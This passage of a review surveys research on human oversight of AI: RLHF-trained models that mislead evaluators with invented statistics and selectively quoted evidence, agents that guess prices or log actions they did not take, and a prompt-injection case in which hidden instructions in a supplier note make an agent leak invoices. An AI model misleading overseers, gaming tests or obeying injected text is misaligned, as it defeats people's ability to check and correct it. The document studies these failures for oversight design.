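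The researchers then combined AI and human judgements, accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and using a majority vote of raters for the rest. Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 89.3 per cent with unassisted raters and 91.3 per cent with raters who saw quotations. People judged only 15 per cent of the sentences, so a gain of 13 points on those raised overall accuracy by only 2 points.

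Some of this gain probably came from practice, because many of the raters who saw quotations had taken part before. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent across all sentences, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3 per cent. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences (p = 0.647), and the full explanation with verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate overall (p = 0.004). Advice that is right 60 per cent of the time may help beginners, but following it does more harm to the accuracy of raters who are already right much more often than that.

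### Training on approval

In the experiments described so far, readers judged text from models that had already been trained. But training a model on people's ratings can shift its text towards what raters prefer. Zhou and colleagues found that people who compare answers for training data are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that such preferences may be one reason models' explanations sound more certain than their internal probabilities warrant.

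Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on evaluators directly. They trained small language models, with about seven billion parameters, on two tasks: answering a two-choice question about a long passage and arguing for the choice, and writing a program to solve a problem. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

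For the questions, the researchers trained the models with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators mostly tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model when a program passed its two simplest tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgements almost as closely as those judgements correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

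Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python well judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table gives the results before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval (points) | Mistaken judgements | Wrong outputs accepted |
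|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators made more mistakes after the models were trained than they would have by tossing a coin. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

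Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject. One began by defending choice A and ended by defending choice B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free academic journals, and an evaluator gave them as a reason to agree. Others quoted real parts of the passage selectively.

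The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test.

The time limits probably increased the effect on questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators with three minutes had to depend on the model's argument. Many overseers are short of time too, but the result doesn't show how well unhurried experts would do.

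Detecting such text automatically may also be difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. It detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the programs in this study.

Later experiments used more capable systems and found the same weakness in readers, though they did not compare models before and after training on approval. In 2025, DeepMind's raters did worse than unassisted people when a fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro gave them well-organised reasons for a wrong verdict.

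### Why persuasive text is a weak basis for oversight

Lang and colleagues' theory predicts that training on ratings favours whatever looks best to the evaluator. With simple accept-or-reject judgements, the share of outputs she approves is

approval = P(right) × P(accept | right) + P(wrong) × P(accept | wrong)

Training can raise approval by making the model right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose a model is right half the time, and an evaluator accepts 70 per cent of its right answers and 41 per cent of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55.5 per cent. If more persuasive writing raises her acceptance of wrong answers to 65 per cent, as in the first row of the table, approval rises by 12 points. To gain as much only by being right more often, the model would have to be right 91 per cent of the time. If that is much harder to learn, training will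 tend to make the model more persuasive instead.

An interface that consists mainly of the model's own explanation can therefore mislead its readers. They may have learned that consistent arguments and precise figures usually accompany right answers, but a model can produce both for a wrong answer, and training on readers' approval rewards it for doing so. A test of the interface on an earlier model may then overestimate how well it works with the next model.

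An interface can also provide evidence from elsewhere, so readers may not need to depend on that explanation. The quotations in DeepMind's experiment came from websites, and a program checked that they were copied word for word. This prevents invented quotations, but not selective ones. The fact-checker also used a reward model trained on people's preferences to choose which of its attempts to display. If developers trained the fact-checker more heavily on approval, it might learn to choose quotations that persuade. A search that the reader controls, or a separate system that isn't rewarded for her approval, would be safer.

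Another remedy is a critic, an AI that points out flaws in an answer. In their review of earlier work, Jain and colleagues report that OpenAI's CriticGPT was better than individual people at finding errors, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that finds more real flaws also tends to report more false ones. Debate, in which AIs argue for opposing answers, has mainly helped when the AIs had information that the judge lacked. In DeepMind's own experiment, showing raters two opposing cases neither helped nor harmed them, possibly because the text was so long that they ignored it. The model had also not been trained to argue both sides.

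Someone still has to judge what an AI critic writes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends showing raters AI critiques, but warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. So a critic offers the most protection when it points to something the rater can verify, such as an input that makes a program fail.

Developers can also change training to reward a model more for answers that pass a reliable check. Wen and colleagues trained comparison models on true correctness instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. But this method requires knowing the right answers, and developers often don't know them for the tasks where they most need human judgement. A weaker check can fail in the same way as a human evaluator. The two simplest tests failed this way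 when the model learned to write programs that passed them but failed the rest.

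## Experiments with computer-using agents: reviewing plans, traces and summaries

A computer-using agent operates a web browser and other programs on someone's behalf. Checking its work is harder than checking a chatbot's answer, because the agent may have made a mistake at a step that its final answer doesn't mention. For example, a user who asks how much an annual museum pass would save her family can't tell from the single figure she gets that the agent left out one of the children.

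### What the user sees

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, combines several displays that are common in such agents. According to *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user sees:

1. A plan, which lists the steps in plain language. She can edit it, and the agent starts only when she accepts it.
2. A line of text for each action, grouped under the steps of the plan. When the agent completes a step, its actions fold away, and a progress bar moves forward.
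3. The browser itself, which she can take over at any time, and screenshots linked to the actions.
4. Requests to approve certain actions.
5. A final answer, with any files the agent has made.

The agent can scroll a page without asking but must always ask before it uploads a file. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a separate language model decides whether the user needs to approve. The agent asks for approval of actions that may be harmful or hard to undo. It doesn't have to ask when it guesses a ticket price, so the user has to find that kind of mistake in the trace.

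Most steps in an agent's trace don't help a person check its answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 traces from web agents and marked the steps a person would need to see. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed. The others included loading homepages, failed clicks and searches that found nothing useful.

### Errors people missed in an ordinary trace

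In the first of three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI. All worked for one large technology firm and knew similar agents. Each ran three tasks at once and could edit the plans, take over the browser and try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got these results:

- Putting a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket went wrong in 1 of 9 attempts.
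- Listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe website went wrong in 5 of 10.
- Working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium went wrong in 10 of 12.

In the aquarium task, a family of two adults and children aged 5 and 2 planned four visits in a year. Six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. If the estimate for one child was $5 too high, the saving over four visits would be $20 too high, but the final figure wouldn't look odd.

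The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, and only two participants noticed. One happened to be watching at the right moment, and Magentic-UI had prompted the other. Ticket prices also varied by day, so the answer depended on which days the family would visit.

The trace itself was sometimes false. In the one pizza order that failed, the log listed three added items, but the basket contained only two. The participant believed the log.

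Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or looked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. Several had doubts about what the agent was doing but didn't check, including the participant mentioned earlier who saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website. Others had lower standards than the task implied. One noticed that a recipe was missing from the list and decided that five out of six was "probably good enough".

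*Magentic-UI* reports a usability score of 74.58 out of 100 from what appear to be the same sessions, and three quarters of participants agreed the system was easy to use. People can therefore find an interface pleasant while missing most of the errors in a task.

### Three ways to shorten the trace

The second study tested three shorter displays, again with 12 employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first. The researchers made the displays by hand:

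- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links from its claims to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer must meet, ticked if the agent had met them, and the assumptions the agent had made.

The full trace was also always available. Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and returned to find it finished, then judged whether its answer was right.

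| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so each display is only three judgements ahead of the one above it. Each display had its own three tasks, two of which had wrong answers, so the specification may have done best partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to find. During the study, the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable verdict for some tasks, and counted it as correct for those.

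When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Others were reassured because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people treat a reasonable process as a sign of a correct result, and that displaying the process can therefore encourage overreliance.

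A calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable for 95 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. A user who sees a reasonable-looking process should raise her estimate of the chance that the answer is right from 50 to only 54 per cent. Suppose she instead sees a screenshot that appears to confirm the answer, and such screenshots exist for 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Her estimate should then rise from 50 to 82 per cent.

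In the aquarium task, almost any competent agent would look up the passes and the tickets, then subtract. The errors occurred within those steps, and a flowchart with a box for "find ticket prices" would look the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up.

Seeing the process helped some participants. One caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check on whether a reviewer had children. Others felt lost without the order of events. Participants went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. The full trace came first when eight participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, but last in the overall ranking by all 12.

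### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted.

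In the aquarium task, the old interface puts the estimated youth price on one line among many, in a step that collapses when complete. A checklist could list the price of a 5-year-old's ticket as a separate requirement, marked with a question mark, and "the family does not live in Washington" as an assumption. The user would see both without opening any steps.

But the researchers based the marks on the agent's own account. If the agent had written that it found the youth price when it had guessed it, the requirement would have received a green tick.

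Twelve new participants from a large technology firm each judged four answers with a copy of the old interface and four with the new one. Magentic-UI had produced the answers with GPT-5, and half of those in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks and their order, and asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer.

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48 (g = 0.18). Readers can use the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report to work out where the two extra correct judgements came from.

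| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (hits) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted (misses) | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time for a hit | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after a hit (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after a miss | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

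People caught the same number of errors with both interfaces. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new one (g = −0.65), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero.

Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). The interval barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats the ratings as independent even though some people gave several.

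The confidence ratings also became less useful. With the old interface, people were much less sure of the answers they wrongly accepted than of those they rightly accepted, so an organisation could have used the ratings to choose which decisions to check again. With the new interface, this difference disappeared.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to this false confidence. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify. For example, nine of the 12 mentioned or showed that they checked calculations, but a correct sum that includes a made-up price still gives the wrong answer.

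All of these participants worked in technology and had used agents before, and every task had a definite right answer. They could browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Checklists written by a program would contain mistakes that the hand-made ones did not.

### Opening the agent's pages

Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern with a different design. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens them live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In one example, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park. The user could see the wrong location highlighted on the page, change it and get the right result without starting again.

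Fourteen people each checked an agent's answers to eight tasks. Half the answers were wrong, and participants submitted the answer they thought was correct for each task. They used HANSEL for four tasks, and for the other four they had the agent's answer with links to its sources. They could read the full trace in both cases.

People who submitted a correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it (p < 0.001). Accuracy was 82 per cent with HANSEL and 75 per cent without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 on a scale of 1 to 7 (p < 0.001).

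Some participants used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others only confirmed that the agent had taken the steps they expected and then accepted its answer, the habit the flowchart seemed to encourage.

HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages, and it missed about 14 per cent of those that human annotators considered important. A user who relies on the selection could overlook an error on a missing page. However, the lack of a supporting page can also be a warning. In one trace, the agent named the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum from general knowledge, without consulting any website, so HANSEL would have no page to show.

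### Editing plans and approving steps

An overseer can also step in before the agent finishes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by then, wrote a plan and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

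| What participants could change | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Tasks carried out correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| Actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| Plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Plan and actions | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in the last column are not significant. Plan quality fell significantly when people could edit, mainly because they made good plans worse. The three plans that started with a perfect score of 5 dropped to between 4.3 and 4.8. When the task was setting alarms, editing also made the agent less likely to do it correctly.

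People's involvement helped when the agent had made a specific mistake that they could fix. In one task, the user wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both into a single step and the agent could take only one action per step. The agent never succeeded with the original plan, but succeeded 10 to 13 per cent of the time when people could edit the plan. In another task, the agent often picked a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent among those who couldn't edit the plan, and from 3 to 22 per cent among those who could.

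He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as well placed if a person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was well placed 50 or 51 per cent of the time in all four groups. Half of the original plans were perfect, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 50 per cent. The researchers attribute the groups' scores to how plausible the plans looked, since even the flawed ones were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

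The measure is somewhat unfair to participants, because a flawed plan could still work. The plan for paying the credit card bill scored 3 out of 5, but the agent paid the bill correctly 78 per cent of the time without human involvement, so someone who trusted that plan was usually right about the outcome.

Involvement made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence. The checklist and HANSEL had the opposite effect, possibly because people who have to repair a plan themselves discover how much they don't know, while people shown prepared evidence feel that someone has already checked it.

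Tests with simulated users suggest that involvement is most useful when the user knows more than the agent. *Magentic-UI* reports that the agent completed 30 per cent of a set of difficult research questions alone, and 52 per cent with help from a language model that played the user and had a human-written plan for each question. Part of this gain came from cases where the simulated user supplied the final answer. The simulated user knew how to solve the task, whereas He and colleagues' participants often knew no more than the agent did.

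### Approval requests

When an agent asks for permission, the user usually sees only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the user has no reason to refuse unless she knows what went into the file.

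In one experiment, 80 volunteers each received one of four kinds of approval request. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action, file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
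| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log in order of time | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The sentence didn't label this a violation, so people still had to compare the agent's actions with the instructions. They could also open the recorded events behind the sentence.

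Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence reduced forbidden approvals from 39 to 29 out of 120, but after statistical adjustment, the likely effect ranges from a reduction of 20 percentage points to an increase of 4. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either version.

People with more information approved fewer actions of both kinds. They told the actions apart better, but they also needed less evidence to refuse. By the formulas given earlier, sensitivity (d′) in the pooled results was 1.26 with the short description, 1.60 with the log and 1.77 with the statement of the consequence. The response criterion (c) fell from 0.75 to 0.35 and then to 0.19.

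Every consequence statement in this experiment was true. In practice, a monitoring program would have to work out the consequence from a record of what the agent did. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, and it detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. If the monitor misses a violation, the statement may be wrong or incomplete. The researchers note that a confident but incorrect statement could make people less careful, and they had not yet tested whether reviewers would notice the error.

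The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models as agents, blocking cut the number of runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 runs each. It also stopped four legitimate tasks for each agent. This suggests using people mainly for cases the monitor can't settle, so that they get fewer requests and have more reason to read each one. Otherwise, approving requests out of habit becomes a problem, because far fewer than half of the requests in everyday use involve forbidden actions.

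A prompt must also describe the action the agent will actually take. Hossain and colleagues cite research on coding agents in which the software could carry out a different action from the one the user approved. Their design therefore takes the details from a separate recorder and checks again if anything changes after approval.

Watching an agent continuously has its own drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight, all on web pages designed to manipulate users. Letting the agent continue counted as approval. According to Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

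### The process or the evidence

Of these experiments, only the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues directly compares a display of the process with one organised around the outcome. The result favoured the outcome display, but the study had few participants and unequal tasks. The advantage did not appear in the third study, where people caught no more errors with the checklist and full trace together than with the trace alone.

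Evidence for an outcome shows only what the agent found. In the tuna task, the agent usually failed because it didn't scroll far enough down the page. Its list of recipes could be incomplete even if a genuine screenshot supported each one. To catch this, the user needs to know where the agent did not look. One participant in the third study complained that they could check certain facts but not whether the search was complete. A useful display would include abandoned searches and unread pages, which a tidy account of the process leaves out.

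The source of the evidence may matter more than how an interface arranges it. If an agent falsely claims that it added three items to a basket, that claim can appear in a flowchart, a log or a checklist, even though the basket itself shows two. HANSEL's live pages and Hossain and colleagues' recorder both let the user check the agent's work without relying on the agent's own description of it.

Even good evidence helps only if the user examines it. These participants knew they were being tested, and most had a few minutes for each decision. Several people in the third study doubted they would check so carefully in daily life, and one said they "can shut [their] brain off" when using such systems.

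## Deployed systems: usage records, accidents, field studies and interviews

Developers can record what overseers do in everyday use, but they rarely ask overseers what they believe about the system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses usage records from Claude Code, an agent that writes, edits and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can refuse, interrupt the agent while it works, or turn on full auto-approval so that it stops asking.

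### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

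Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its view, new users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same figures under a heading that said experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the rate of interruptions nearly doubled but users still interrupted fewer than one turn in ten.

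Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may have changed a default setting they disliked. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

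Users interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19 per cent, the user had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements.

Approval rates are even harder to interpret, because a careful user would approve nearly everything if the agent nearly always proposed something sensible, and so would an inattentive user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic, people were using Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week by early 2026, which is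 enough time to form such a habit.

Laboratory results on approval requests show that the overall approval rate is a poor measure of how well people catch forbidden actions. With short descriptions, Hossain and colleagues' participants approved 92 per cent of legitimate actions and 55 per cent of forbidden ones. If one request in a hundred were forbidden, they would approve 91.6 per cent of all requests. If they caught every forbidden action and still approved 92 per cent of legitimate ones, the overall rate would be 91.1 per cent. A developer who saw only the overall rate could hardly distinguish these two cases, although in the first, participants approve more than half of the forbidden actions.

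Users can also approve the same command because of different beliefs. One has read the command and expects it to be safe, another hasn't read it but knows that she can restore the old files, and a third thinks the agent never makes serious mistakes. To distinguish these cases, a developer could ask a sample of users what they expect a command to do before they approve it. The developer could also insert harmless test requests that break the user's instructions and count how many people refuse them.

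Records of how often people intervene also can't show on their own whether they understand the system better. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Improvements in the agent could account for both changes, even if the staff understood it no better than before.

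Anthropic estimates that, among customers who build their own agents on Claude, a human was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. These figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. They also don't measure whether the human understood the action.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the high rate of approvals makes the concern reasonable. Anthropic proposes instead that people monitor agents and intervene when it matters, which requires them to recognise when they need to intervene. It also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so the same approach may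 work less well in medicine or law.

### What developers do when they oversee agents

Interviews can reveal some of the beliefs that usage records leave out. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and nearly all used coding agents several times a week. They described four kinds of oversight:

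- Before a task, they set limits, for instance by writing standing instructions or listing files the agent must never delete.
- During planning, they draft a plan with the agent, divide the work into small pieces and sometimes write the most important lines of code themselves.
- While the agent works, they can read its log and stop it.
- Afterwards, they review and test the code.

Most of the developers never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Some instead watched for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. This mental model helps the developer judge when to be suspicious, but she can apply it without following what the agent is doing. Similar signs may have prompted some of the interruptions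 in Anthropic's records.

Developers could not always correct an agent after stopping it. One developer found that an agent did not recover when given better information halfway through a task, so the developer had to rewrite the instructions and start again.

Developers discussed reviewing finished code more than any other kind of oversight. They found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and there was a lot of it. When they asked for a correction, the agent sometimes changed other parts too, so they had to review everything again. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

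To save time, many used shortcuts. Each relies on a belief about the agent or its output:

| Shortcut | What the developer has to believe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Check the plan instead of the code | The agent does what it planned | The agent departs from the plan |
| Check the test results instead of the code | The tests cover everything important | The code passes the tests but fails elsewhere |
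| Skim the code or the agent's summary | Serious mistakes are easy to see | The mistake is subtle, or the summary omits it |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent knows enough to be right | Nobody involved can recognise the mistake |

One developer argued that if people could guarantee the quality of the tests, they would never need to look at the code. That quality is hard to guarantee. Students in Wen and colleagues' study wrote their own tests and still accepted programs that failed most of the full set of tests.

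Careful reading doesn't replace knowledge of the subject either. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit".

Another developer gave the same instructions to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. Suppose each agent is wrong in one report out of ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one report out of a hundred. But if their mistakes come from misreading the same unclear instruction, both could be wrong in as many as one report out of ten, and their agreement would be no reason to trust the result more.

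Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more code than anyone can read. Some shortcut is unavoidable, but the interviews can't show which ones are safe, because nobody counted the mistakes each let through. The participants were also experienced programmers at well-resourced companies. People who know less about software may have even less accurate beliefs about when an agent will fail.

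### Pilots who lacked a correct model of their aircraft

Developers can often undo an agent's mistakes, but pilots may have only seconds to correct an automated system. After a crash, official investigators reconstruct what the crew saw, did and had learned in training, so their reports contain evidence, missing from usage records, about what the crew believed.

In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2014), in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, found that the pilot had misunderstood the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power and normally maintains the speed the crew has chosen. During the approach, he selected a mode that made the aircraft start to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the power back to idle. This switched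 the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled speed. He thought it still did, and the aircraft became dangerously slow.

Human factors researchers call this mode confusion, meaning that the operator is wrong about which mode an automated system is in or what that mode does. The cockpit display showed the word HOLD, but the pilot did not understand how that mode affected speed. The Board found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not explained the system adequately. It also criticised the crew for failing to monitor the airspeed, which was also displayed, and listed fatigue as a contributing factor.

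The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had even less information. Their Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that the flight manuals and pilot training contained no guidance on MCAS. An error during development had also left inactive an alert that should have warned the pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed.

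The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew had no guidance on MCAS either, but they switched off the electric trim, which stopped the system from moving the nose, and landed safely. They also had help from a third pilot in the cockpit. Their entry in the aircraft's log didn't mention switching off the trim, so the next crew didn't learn what had worked.

Better information would probably have helped the second crew, but the first crew avoided a crash without it. The committee listed nine contributing factors, including maintenance mistakes and a design that relied on a single sensor. Investigators can establish that a crew lacked a particular fact and explain how this affected their decisions, but they can't repeat the flight with a better-informed crew. They also seldom study the many flights on which crews with the same false belief landed safely.

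A second 737 MAX crash shows why knowing what to do may not be enough. Before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines how to respond to the fault. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators (2019), the crew used the switches that had saved the earlier flight, but then could not move the trim by hand. The crew had learned and taken the recommended action, but it did not bring the aircraft back under control.

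### Graders who could not stop grading

Most oversight is routine, and an overseer may spend hours reading output that contains few serious mistakes. Whether she finds them depends partly on what she thinks her job is. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Cedric Faas and others ran four workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. In each workshop, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

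Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they did not have time to do this and that it saved no work. One participant knew the task was oversight but "reverted to old habits" because the answers looked like an ordinary exam.

After discussion, the groups chose to check only some answers, but they disagreed about which. Some checked answers with full marks, to find points that students did not deserve. One participant felt bad about this because it could only lower people's marks. Others preferred to check students just below the pass mark, where a mistake by the AI could make someone fail unfairly. Either way, the groups would find one kind of mistake and miss another, so an organisation has to decide which kind matters more before designing the display.

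The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. All four groups included ways to sort or group the answers, and some added estimates of the AI's certainty. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer and kept only one for finishing the task. They thought a button beside every answer would tempt people to grade everything again.

This is an unusual way for an interface to change beliefs, since it corrects what the overseer believes about her own role rather than about the AI. The groups did not test their designs, so nobody knows whether graders would find more mistakes without the buttons. Graders might also skip answers they should have checked.

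### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, tried some of these ideas in a real job by following eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course had introduced a chatbot to help its 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week. The tutors commented on how the chatbot should have behaved, for example when it gave away too much of an answer.

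The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave out four questionnaires. They wanted to know whether tutors found the work stimulating and tolerable, and whether it gave them a sense of mastery, enough freedom and connection with other people. These qualities matter for oversight because a bored or discouraged reviewer may stop paying attention.

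At the first workshop, tutors had few complaints about their freedom or workload, but they found the task repetitive. Seven of the eight were unsure whether their comments had any effect. The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one said commenting felt "like giving an opinion".

In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What it did | What happened |
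|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Seven tutors valued the control, and the work became more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors show a conversation to the others with a comment | Tutors gained a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Useful, but tutors wanted it more often |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | One tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
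| Student messaging | Let tutors send a message to a student | Some tutors could address specific problems, but students couldn't reply |
| Change to the assistant | Revised the assistant's instructions in line with the tutors' comments | The purpose of the work became clearer, but this happened only once |

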